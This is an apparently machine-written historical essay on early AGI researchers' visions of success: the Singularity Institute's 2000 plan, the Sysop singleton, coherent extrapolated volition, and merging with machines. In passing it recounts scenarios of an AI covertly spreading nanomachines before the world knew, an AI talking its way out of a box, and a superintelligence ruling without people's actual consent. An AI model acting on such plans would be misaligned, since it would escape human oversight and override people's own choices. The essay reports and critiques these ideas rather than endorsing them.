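# What early AGI researchers expected success to look like, 2000 to 2020

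## Who were the early AGI researchers, and how do we know what they expected?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Between 2000 and 2020, a small number of programmers, academics and entrepreneurs set out to build it, while nearly everyone else in AI worked on programs for a single job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Many of them wrote down what they thought would follow if they succeeded. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) describes possible results of AGI ranging from help with the world's problems to human extinction, and the early researchers' own expectations covered much the same range. Several of these researchers later founded or ran companies that now lead the field.

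### The vocabulary

Some of the ideas are older than the groups that took them up. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after, as Bostrom (2005) recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*.

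Researchers after 2000 used a handful of terms for the parts of this story:

- Human-level AI is about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. A program that a firm could train as a bookkeeper this month and as a paralegal the next would qualify.
- A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, as a machine would be that outdid the leading mathematicians at proofs and the leading generals at planning.
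- The singularity is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, or the era of very rapid change that people expected to follow it. A decade in which machines made a century's worth of inventions would fit.
- A seed AI starts below human level, and its designers mean it to improve its own design until it passes that level. Imagine a mediocre programmer whose only project is its own source code.
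- Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes a weekend and slow if it takes thirty years.

Researchers defined AGI differently, so two people who both forecast it for 2030 may have been forecasting different machines. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, and Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur who organised much of the field's early activity, wrote in 2007 that an AGI needs only the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience. A system could meet that definition while knowing less than a child. Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) also lists stricter definitions, including a machine that can solve every problem humans can. Goertzel (2007) disliked the phrase "human-level AI", partly because he thought it set the goal too low and partly because nobody could say what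 "level" a radically non-human mind had reached.

### From a mailing list to OpenAI

The earliest of the groups formed around the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. Its members were transhumanists, who thought people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The institute ran conferences, but its mailing list probably mattered more. Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded a rival association in 1998, wrote that the quality of such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best exchanges were well ahead of anything in print. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the surviving archive at about 256,000 messages and lists the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson among the members.

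Another member was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who, at nineteen, grew tired of talk. In April 1999 he announced a separate list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. His announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), explains that he would screen every member and admit people for their time, brains, influence or money. He expected to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest, because the movement had more brains than money. Members were not to discuss whether a future was desirable in principle, and they could cite philosophy, ethics or morality only briefly. Those discussions belonged on the Extropian list.

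In September 1999, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how institutes like theirs had found their first funders and become nonprofits. In July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to have goals that were good for people and would stay that way. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* covers the organisation's history, including its annual Singularity Summits, which began in 2006, and its change of name in 2013.

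Goertzel's group was more interested in building systems, and gave the field its name. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Kurzweil preferred "strong AI", but Goertzel thought its opposite, "weak AI", was insulting to existing systems and their makers, since the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI", John Searle's term, for the claim that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of echoing the *g* factor that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously", he recalled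 in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), but nobody offered anything better.

A few years later someone pointed out to him that Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had already used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and he was concerned about a war machine that could run itself. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could learn general knowledge, reason with it, and be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. His examples ranged from managing a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious. This definition is demanding and practical, because it depends on whether a machine can replace people at work. Gubrud's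 is the earliest known use of the term, but the field took it from Legg and Goertzel.

The people who adopted it held their first meeting, a workshop of about 40 researchers, in Washington in May 2006. Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) collects the workshop's papers. The group began its own conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because, as Wang explains, its view of intelligence was not widely shared in mainstream AI. The main American AI association still cooperated with the conferences from the start, as Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang note in *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013).

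Legg left this circle for a doctorate in Switzerland and then a post at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer. In 2010 the two of them and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems, according to a 2023 TIME profile of Legg. OpenAI followed in 2015, backed by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2015 as a year when worry about AI was becoming respectable. These organizations had money to hire, and by 2020 they had moved the pursuit of AGI well beyond mailing lists.

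The groups shared people as well as ideas. Yudkowsky attended Goertzel's 2006 workshop. Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007, and a grant from the institute helped start his OpenCog software project. When Legg published a forecast on his blog in 2009, David McFadzean graphed it and Carl Shulman challenged it in the comments. Both men had earlier played the human guard in Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, role-plays in which he played an imprisoned AI and talked his way out. In 2011 Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, sat in on a phone call between the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn about the institute's work. Agreement among these people about what to expect is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had been reading one another's work and arguing with one another for years.

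### A small field, and partly a hidden one

Early in 2007 Goertzel guessed that out of 2,000 people at an AI conference, at least 50 (2.5 percent) would be interested in talking about human-level general intelligence. He called this progress. Five years earlier, mainstream AI conferences had held no workshops on the subject. The figure is an advocate's impression rather than a count.

The history of AI explains much of this. The field began with the goal of building thinking machines, but several ambitious projects failed to reach it. In the 1970s and 1980s, most researchers turned to specific problems, and according to Wang, general-purpose systems became almost taboo as a subject. In 2006, he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence: What it is, and what it should be* that what AI is at present "is not what it should be". In 2020, after eight years of rapid progress in deep learning, the Global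 Catastrophic Risk Institute found that most AI research still dealt with narrow systems.

Some researchers kept their interest in AGI to themselves. In the comments under his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Legg told a reader that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and kept the term out of their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank". Goertzel had noticed something similar at the 2006 workshop, where many of the academics were more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. Both men had reason to want allies, so they may have overestimated how many researchers privately shared their interest. Still, Legg was describing people he knew, and he saw for himself how people reacted to open talk of AGI. He later told TIME that when he raised it with job applicants at DeepMind, a lot of people found the idea "completely bonkers".

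### What the record can show

Given this secrecy and what Legg wrote about cranks, a paper that never mentions AGI proves little about its author's expectations. Technical papers are the most careful documents these researchers left, but they are among the least informative about what the researchers hoped for. For example, Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is a mathematical study of the optimal behaviour of idealised agents in unknown computable environments. It can show what he meant by intelligence and which methods he took seriously.

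Researchers who wrote manifestos did so to recruit, and they tended to sound surer and more united than they were. They also revised their manifestos quickly. Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000 and by September had marked large parts of it obsolete. His *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) circulates in an extended edition that he revised in April 2001, so a sentence in it may have been written more than a year after the date at the top. A manifesto is good evidence of what someone was willing to endorse publicly on a given date.

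Blogs, forum threads and interviews are often the best source, because other people could challenge what was said. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over takeoff in a long exchange of posts, and each had to spell out assumptions he could have left out of a manifesto. When Shulman challenged Legg, Legg conceded that the few people he had asked, who roughly agreed with him, were quite likely a biased selection. But Legg warned that people who argued about AGI online were "a very particular subset" of those working on it, so the written record overrepresents people who joined these arguments.

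Founders raising money for an AGI company had reason to make AGI sound near, valuable and within their team's reach when they spoke to investors. The same founders might stress the danger to a donor who worried about it. Their pitches are useful evidence of what they promised and what they thought would persuade, but poor evidence of their private doubts.

Private emails are better evidence of what the researchers expected, since they wrote them at the time and for one another. The most important set became public as exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct. But the parties to a lawsuit choose exhibits that help their case, and a damning line may have had a reassuring reply that neither side wanted to show. OpenAI's founders were also bargaining with each other over money and control, so even a private email can be an attempt to persuade.

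Memories recorded after 2020, including interviews for profiles and for Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, come from people who already knew how things had turned out. People who succeeded against the odds can easily remember being more confident than they were. People also misremember details when they have nothing at stake. In 2011 Goertzel dated his own book to 2005, though it came out in 2006. He also recalled meeting Gubrud at the second AGI conference, in 2010, but the annual series began in 2008, so the 2010 conference was the third. Web pages can also mix what was written at the time with later recollections. Wang put his introduction online in 2007 but last updated it in February 2026, so its account of the early years may have been written much later than 2007.

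A forecast therefore counts in this report only if someone wrote it down at the time. Later recollections can supply motives and context, but they are labelled as recollections. Records made at the time can still be wrong. Yudkowsky's message of 5 April 1999 set the launch of his list for 11 April, but the charter he pasted underneath gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th". March 11 was a Thursday that year, and the March date has since appeared in Timelines. However, a reader with the original text can catch this kind of error.

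The rule changes the date of Legg's best-known forecast. In his post at the end of 2009, he wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for the past ten years. In 2023 he told TIME that his prediction, which by then was a 50 percent chance by 2028, went back more than two decades, to when he was a software engineer who had just read Kurzweil. He may well have believed something similar in 1999, but the years he gave in these two recollections are three years apart, and neither recollection was written down in 1999. On this evidence, the forecast counts from 2009.

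## What did the Singularity Institute think a friendly superintelligence would do?

In 2000, Yudkowsky mainly wanted a superintelligence that would keep people alive. He published *The Plan to Singularity* that year, at age twenty, about seven months before he co-founded the Singularity Institute. He wrote that the project would succeed once there was "at least one transhuman", meaning a mind smarter than a human's, strong enough to prevent disaster and lead the way from there. Failure was any event that sterilised Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, because nobody would be left to try again. A war that killed billions would probably count as a partial failure.

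Neither definition describes life afterwards. Yudkowsky expected humanity to destroy itself on its current course, and wrote that people could not afford to be picky about which kind of singularity they got.

He was worried about nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things atom by atom, including weapons and more machines. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. Gubrud's 1997 article on arms races helped convince him. He expected that, at the current pace, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. He also thought that trying to suppress a technology only made it do more damage, so the only option he saw was to make AI arrive sooner.

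He also planned for losing the race. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space, because any surviving group would sooner or later write an AI. If the prospect of it set off a nuclear war, he wanted records of AI research stored somewhere likely to survive, perhaps in Australia. He put the survival of the species ahead of the survival of individuals, himself included.

### From open source to a private team

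Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to build, so he wanted to spread the work across volunteers and companies. Volunteers would write a programming language called Flare and a general framework for AI programs called Aicore, and give both away. Aicore would start as a programmer's assistant that found bugs and made software cheaper to write. He put information technology at half of American capital spending, so companies would have good reason to adopt and improve the framework. Their programs would share useful discoveries through a common pool. In time the AI would learn to understand and rewrite machine code, including its own. A dedicated team would then use all this to build a seed AI called Elisson.

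Yudkowsky's evidence that this could work was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in areas from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt at an artificial mind, and found this comforting because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain.

When its AI, Elisson, looked ready, the institute would quietly rent the best supercomputer it could afford. Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass through human level quickly and then design nanotechnology. To help it, he suggested keeping a small laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Within a few days or weeks, tiny self-copying machines would spread in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. The world would find out only then. Pain would end, and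 the 150,000 deaths that happen every day would stop.

He wanted engineers to decide how to program this AI. He most feared that a board of wealthy donors would lose its nerve at the last moment or insist on rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought unworkable. His first answer to who should decide was "Well, me, of course", and his more impartial one was whoever knew the most about the seed AI. He rejected a vote, even of the whole planet, because it would turn an engineering question into a political one.

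The open-source part of the plan lasted only a few months. In May 2000, Yudkowsky released a new version of his design for a seed AI. In the announcement, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), he told the Extropians that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He later added a note to the plan, saying that he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources than he had thought. A private team could build it in three stages, without an industry behind it, and the old strategy would remain as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder. So he closed the project because he had become more confident, and he did not cite safety as a reason. The institute kept Flare for a while, formally launching its development in July 2001 and cancelling it in 2003, according to Timelines.

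### The Sysop

After the institute opened, Yudkowsky wrote more about what a superintelligence would do once it had prevented catastrophe. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length work mostly about how to design an AI's goals, he summarized what he wanted from a superintelligence as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Because only the involuntary forms would be eliminated, people would still be free to take risks with their own lives.

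His best-known picture of such a world was the "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. In it, a superintelligence manages the solar system's matter roughly as an operating system manages a computer's memory. People can do what they like with their share, except hurt someone else without consent. The superintelligence is a singleton, meaning a single power with no superior or rival.

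Brian Atkins, another of the institute's founders, defended the idea on the Extropian mailing list in August 2001. He argued that someone has to control matter, and that once everyone has nanotechnology and AI, a single disaster can kill everybody. He thought the threat would grow as people became more powerful, and asked what stable state there could be other than a Sysop or total death.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, replied in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001) that stable states are dead states. He preferred a society that kept growing and changing, in which disasters happened but people also developed countermeasures. He had two technical objections to the Sysop:

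- Some threats may be undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing can show whether they are dangerous. The Sysop would have to forbid everything it could not check, which would stop people from developing, or else let some threats through.
- An enlightened despot needs accurate information about what everyone wants. To get it, the Sysop would have to process about as much information as the rest of society put together, and it would have to grow whenever society did. Society could end up spending most of its resources on watching itself.

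A reply in the same thread, *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, said that the scenario would happen only if a Friendly AI decided it was best, and that the AI could change its mind later. Yudkowsky had already taken this position in March, in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001). He wrote that nobody would program a Sysop, but that a Friendly superintelligence would take on the role if it judged that this served people best, and drop it if it turned out to be wrong. In an emergency bad enough to break the arrangement, people could leave without a Sysop, though he thought torture and child abuse might then return to the universe.

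This answers the worry about rigidity, but not Sandberg's point about information, which applies however kind or flexible the Sysop is. The two sides also disagreed about how destructive weapons would be. If one attack can kill everyone, Sandberg's society can't learn from the disaster and develop countermeasures. The case for a single protector is much weaker if attacks are survivable, and Sandberg thought the Sysop's supporters had simply assumed they wouldn't be.

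Other people objected to having a ruler at all. In December, Yudkowsky answered in *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001) that they were imagining a human one. People evolved among other humans and have good reason to fear powerful human minds, he argued, but a superintelligence with no wish to boss anyone around could be as safe as a law of physics. It would, for example, take no interest in anyone's sex life. Gordon Worley, another member of the list, had proposed a version in which the protection worked without any conscious mind. Yudkowsky thought this version less plausible, though people were less likely to mistake it for a god or a tribal chief.

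He also described the Sysop as "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". He discussed it so he could say that war between superhuman minds had at least one known solution, and he left the choice to the first Friendly superintelligence. The argument assumes that engineers could make an AI's motives that reliable, and in 2001 nobody had shown how.

*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a pseudonymous recollection of a talk by Yudkowsky at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001, gives a blunter version of the scenario. It describes an audience of five and a proposal for a superintelligence with absolute control. Yudkowsky may have put it that way in person, but the recollection was written more than twenty years later, and he was more careful in his emails of 2001.

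### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), first titled "Collective Volition", proposed whose wishes a superintelligence should follow when choosing the future and how to work them out. He wrote that the paper dealt only with what a Friendly AI should aim for. Making an AI keep any chosen aim while it rewrote itself and choosing an aim that did not accidentally wipe out humanity were separate problems. He thought avoiding an accidental extinction was the hard part. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

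Yudkowsky began with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI that gave Fred box A would follow his instruction but not get him the diamond.

CEV applies this idea to everyone alive, which in 2004 meant about six billion people. The AI would model each person in as much detail as it needed and estimate what that person would want after four changes:

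- They knew more. Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They thought faster, or better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, find a simpler way and prefer it.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Most people have feelings or habits they would get rid of if they could, and the AI would take this into account.
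- They had "grown up farther together". People change their minds by arguing and living with others, so the AI would not model each person as if they had spent their life alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky's example of the third change also involves Fred, who has now decided to murder a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and invented this reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day not to hate anyone. As the AI extrapolates Fred's growth, this hope gets stronger. With less hatred, Fred would reject the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

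He did not think people should treat each other this way. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle it, because humans are bad at predicting one another and too eager to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. He thought an AI could go further, but it would have to keep track of how far it had gone, which he called distance. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the extrapolated wish if someone explained it to him. At a medium distance, as in Steve's case, Fred would agree only after a lot of education and argument. At a long distance, Fred would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

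The AI would then combine the results, giving more weight to wishes that were strong and clear. It would discount a wish if the person's extrapolated self contradicted itself ("muddle") or if the prediction was very uncertain ("spread"). Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent.

Where wishes conflicted, the AI would more readily prevent something than bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI was supposed to leave the question open and call a programmer,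 or shut down, rather than guess.

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting process meant mainly to work out what humanity would want to replace it. The replacement could be a different AI, a constitution, a legislature or nothing at all. He guessed that people would want a small set of background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, that worked like laws of nature. Ageing and death are currently rules of this kind, and he hoped people would replace them. The AI would not manage the details of anyone's life. As people grew wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their volitions, and direct voting could take over.

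### Why the programmers must not choose

Yudkowsky changed his mind about how much say the programmers should have. In 2000, he wanted to leave the deepest questions to them and keep everyone else out. By 2004, he was calling them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more of a vote than anyone else. He admitted that their choice of starting process could make a huge difference, but he did not want them to choose the outcome.

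One of his reasons was that they would leave things out. He put this in terms of a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are. Suppose human values add up like this, with each term standing for one human drive:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

If human values were a utility function with 245 terms, a team that wrote ten commandments for its AI might, at best, copy the first ten terms imperfectly, as V₁ to V₁₀. The AI would then act on those ten and ignore the other 235. It might keep everyone safe but take away their liberty, because liberty was not on the list. The number 245 is only an illustration, and Yudkowsky noted that human psychology does not really run on utility functions. The argument depends only on people caring about many more things than anyone can write down.

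The programmers could also be wrong about morality without knowing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that many living people could remember racially segregated buses. Later generations might be just as shocked by something everyone in 2004 considered normal, and an AI with fixed principles would have made it permanent.

Yudkowsky tested his proposal by imagining that al-Qaeda had programmers skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and honestly afraid of getting it wrong. He argued that telling them to adopt Western values would be useless, just as it would be useless for them to tell him to follow the Qur'an. The only advice that each side could both give and accept was to extrapolate what everyone would want, without favouring anyone. Yudkowsky therefore took that advice himself, and he hoped it would also give people less reason to fight over who built the first AI.

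The programmers would keep the power to stop the AI. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", Yudkowsky wrote. They might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who could only approve or veto the predicted outcome. Yudkowsky was wary even of this, since he expected any good future to contain something horrifying to people today. Someone from 1800 shown the America of 2000 might have vetoed it over interracial marriage. If the first attempt failed, he thought the programmers could try perhaps two other ways of extrapolating before they were in effect choosing the answer they liked.

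### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky accepted that people's extrapolated wishes might never converge. He said the process must not force agreement, because humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. He still expected some agreement, partly because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which the AI would correct. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, as when two peoples hate each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add together. This second argument is a hopeful analogy rather than evidence. And while more knowledge can settle a disagreement about which policy saves more lives, it may not settle one about whether lives matter more than tradition.

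Even if most people's wishes did converge, they might converge on something cruel. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20 percent of people cared about being kind. The other 80 percent might agree that anyone could do anything with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. He called this "a real possibility". He felt that most people want to be better, but wrote that this feeling was worthless as reasoning. Still, he refused to write protections into the starting process. When a correspondent, Christian Rovner, said that some rights should hold whatever the majority thinks, Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten such rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights to whatever replaced CEV. Until then, only the Last Judge and the off switch could protect people from a bad majority.

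Yudkowsky proposed counting the wishes of living humans first and letting them decide whether to add others, such as chimpanzees. Rovner preferred a system in which each person's wishes governed only that person. Yudkowsky replied that it was safer to start with a collective system, because humanity could move from that to an individual one but not the other way round. Rovner's system also posed a problem for infants, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and an AI that respected only the infant's own wishes might turn it into something else. People could change the collective system later, but only if the first group agreed, so a majority that excluded chimpanzees could keep excluding them.

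Letting one small team act for everyone is harder to justify. Samantha Atkins, another correspondent, called the AI an alien "gift" and asked why humanity should not improve itself instead. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers and donors were human, so humanity would still be solving its own problems. He added that if anyone needed to take moral responsibility for the rescue, the institute and its donors could. He answered the complaint that nobody had the right to choose for everyone by saying that some team would build the first superintelligence anyway and would have to give it some goal, and that his plan was the fairest he could find.

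But the plan does not require anyone's permission. The AI would act on its prediction of what people would agree to if they were wiser and better informed, and they would have no way to check that prediction. Anyone who thinks authority over others requires their actual consent will find the plan illegitimate even if it works perfectly. Yudkowsky's case is strongest if the alternative is a worse AI built by someone else, and he believed it was.

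Yudkowsky was less attached to the details of CEV than some of his readers were. In a passage he added to the paper, he called it "already obsolete" after two days, because he had confused a process for asking what humanity wants with a description of a nice place to live. He now thought that his rules for weighing wishes mostly belonged to the description, and that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. He also tried to stop people from speculating about what CEV would produce. Anyone who wanted to do so on his mailing list, SL4, first had to donate to the institute. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought permission to argue until the singularity. In a 2022 essay on why he expected AGI to kill everyone, he wrote that CEV was far out of reach for a first attempt at AGI, because what the AI would have to learn was too complicated.

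### Fun Theory

Between December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky posted a series of essays on what he called Fun Theory, about what would make life worth living once people had solved their worst problems. He wanted to answer critics who thought a world without death or hardship would be boring, and to give people working towards a better future something to look forward to.

He had first tried this in an earlier piece, *Singularity Fun Theory*, where he asked whether a person with infinite time could have an infinite amount of fun. He also wanted to show that each extra bit of fun would not need vastly more computing power than the last. In one thought experiment, a woman named Carol carries out by hand every step of a program that runs a superintelligence. The superintelligence is having fun, but Carol soon gets bored, because the same activity can be repetitive step by step and interesting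 as a whole.

The later essays are more about ordinary life. Yudkowsky argued that people would still need challenges, and that winning is less satisfying if someone else has done the work. He thought they would also want new things to learn and lives that improved over time. He worried that a superintelligence that solved each person's problems one by one would leave people with nothing important to do. He preferred it to set fair background rules and then let people run their own lives, much as he had suggested in 2004. He repeated his warning that a good future should frighten a visitor from the present at least a little.

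These essays come closest to describing daily life after success, which the plan of 2000 leaves out. Yudkowsky offered them as his own ideas about what people value. He did not intend for anyone to program them into an AI, since that would have meant giving it another set of commandments, written by him.

### From building to warning

Yudkowsky's hopes for a friendly superintelligence changed less than his view of what would happen without one. In the 2004 paper, he admitted that at sixteen he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" about morality, which led him to think he only needed to build a powerful, self-improving AI and send it on its way. He wrote that he did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. He published the plan at that age, so he may have written parts of it before he gave up the idea. Timelines places the full change between 2000 and 2003, when he came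 to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky saw nanotechnology as the great danger and thought almost any smarter-than-human mind would save people from it. By 2004, he thought that an AI built without solving the problem of Friendliness would probably kill everyone. Faster computers made this more likely, because they let people build an AI by trial and error without understanding it. He worried most about "brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers" with venture capital. He thought they were much more likely than terrorists to build such an AI first, and that the outcome would be the same.

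The institute now had a reason to influence other projects as well as run its own. It had begun doing so in 2001, when it became a tax-exempt charity and Yudkowsky announced that it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects, according to Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Its own work on building AI went slowly. In April 2003, the year it cancelled Flare, Yudkowsky told his mailing list that it needed extremely bright programmers. He hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality, so some of the writing that later made him famous began as a way to recruit AI programmers. Over time the institute also gave less attention to Goertzel's OpenCog, which it had helped to start, and Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010.

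The institute also had to state its purpose on its tax forms, and Timelines has collected the changes. The founding purpose, to create a Friendly AI, stood until 2006. From 2007, it was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and to support a community of researchers. In 2010, the institute changed this to developing the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, and added that it would "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues from the institute's later years under its old name, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, without mentioning building anything.

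In 2013, when the institute became MIRI and turned towards mathematical research, it said its mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". It planned to do research, raise awareness and advise others. It also kept the option of building such an intelligence itself, but listed this last and only "as necessary".

Yudkowsky's attitude to governments changed even more. In 2000, he told his readers to resist regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. He suggested keeping copies of their work overseas, so they could move the project to Australia or China, and being ready to go underground if a country banned AI research completely. By 2025, when he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he was calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

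## Did success mean merging with machines, living beside them or being succeeded by them?

Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to protect people and let them decide for themselves what to become. Goertzel wanted a powerful AI to guard the world for up to two hundred years while people worked out what to do next. Kurzweil thought people would become partly, and eventually mostly, machine. Hugo de Garis, who had spent years trying to build artificial brains, expected machines to replace humanity and thought people should learn to see this as good.

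### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divided the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four run from physics and chemistry, through DNA and brains, to technology. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth "the universe wakes up". Kurzweil therefore saw the merger as the next stage of this history, and he expected it whether or not anyone needed it as protection from AI.

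Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with AGI and summarised his route in three steps:

- Brain–computer interfaces come first. They connect a living brain to a computer, so that a person could, for example, look something up by thinking about it.
- Nanorobots, machines small enough to work inside the brain, then add to its intelligence from within.
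- Uploading comes last. This means copying the information in a brain into a computer, which then runs the mind. An uploaded person could think faster on a faster machine, or make copies.

In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil promised many benefits besides greater intelligence. Nanorobots in the body and the environment would overcome pollution and poverty and greatly lengthen life. They would also provide virtual reality for all the senses and "experience beaming", which would let one person feel what another was feeling. In an essay on the same theme, Kurzweil wrote that people would bring their knowledge, skills and "personality quirks" into the merger, and he saw the result as a continuation of humanity.

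Merging with machines would give people less reason to fear superintelligence, because they would be superintelligent themselves, but Kurzweil did not think it would remove the danger. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he doubted that anyone could yet guarantee a safe AGI. He expected machines to be integrated into society closely enough to pick up its values, so he thought the best available protection was for society to have good values.

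Many people who disagreed with Kurzweil about other things accepted that some kind of merger was possible. In January 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and Goertzel began a long argument about AGI by listing beliefs they shared, one of which was that humans could enhance themselves by merging with technology (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). People disagreed about whether the human part would still matter after a merger.

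De Garis thought that a brain joined to a sufficiently powerful computer would contribute almost nothing. He pointed out that, under the known laws of physics, a grain of sand could in principle do far more computing than the whole human race does now. For example, if a brain and the computer attached to it started out equally powerful and the computer doubled in power every two years, the brain would supply about 3 percent of the total after ten years and about a tenth of one percent after twenty.

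Kurzweil had conceded much of this. He supported connecting brains to computers, but wrote that it would help people keep pace with AGI for only a couple more decades. Uploading avoids the problem, because an uploaded mind speeds up along with its hardware. But Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had proposed uploading as a way to keep up, noted that the human mind evolved for a world very different from the inside of a computer. He thought uploads would lose to minds designed for computers unless they changed into something radically non-human.

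People might change, or even be replaced, without anyone intending it. Hanson imagined employers copying their best uploaded workers, with the workers' consent. After many rounds of copying, most of the population would descend from people who did not mind being copied, accepted deletion as long as another copy survived, and had little interest in raising children. Bostrom worried that people would hand over one skill after another to software modules that did the job better but were not conscious, until nobody experienced anything at all.

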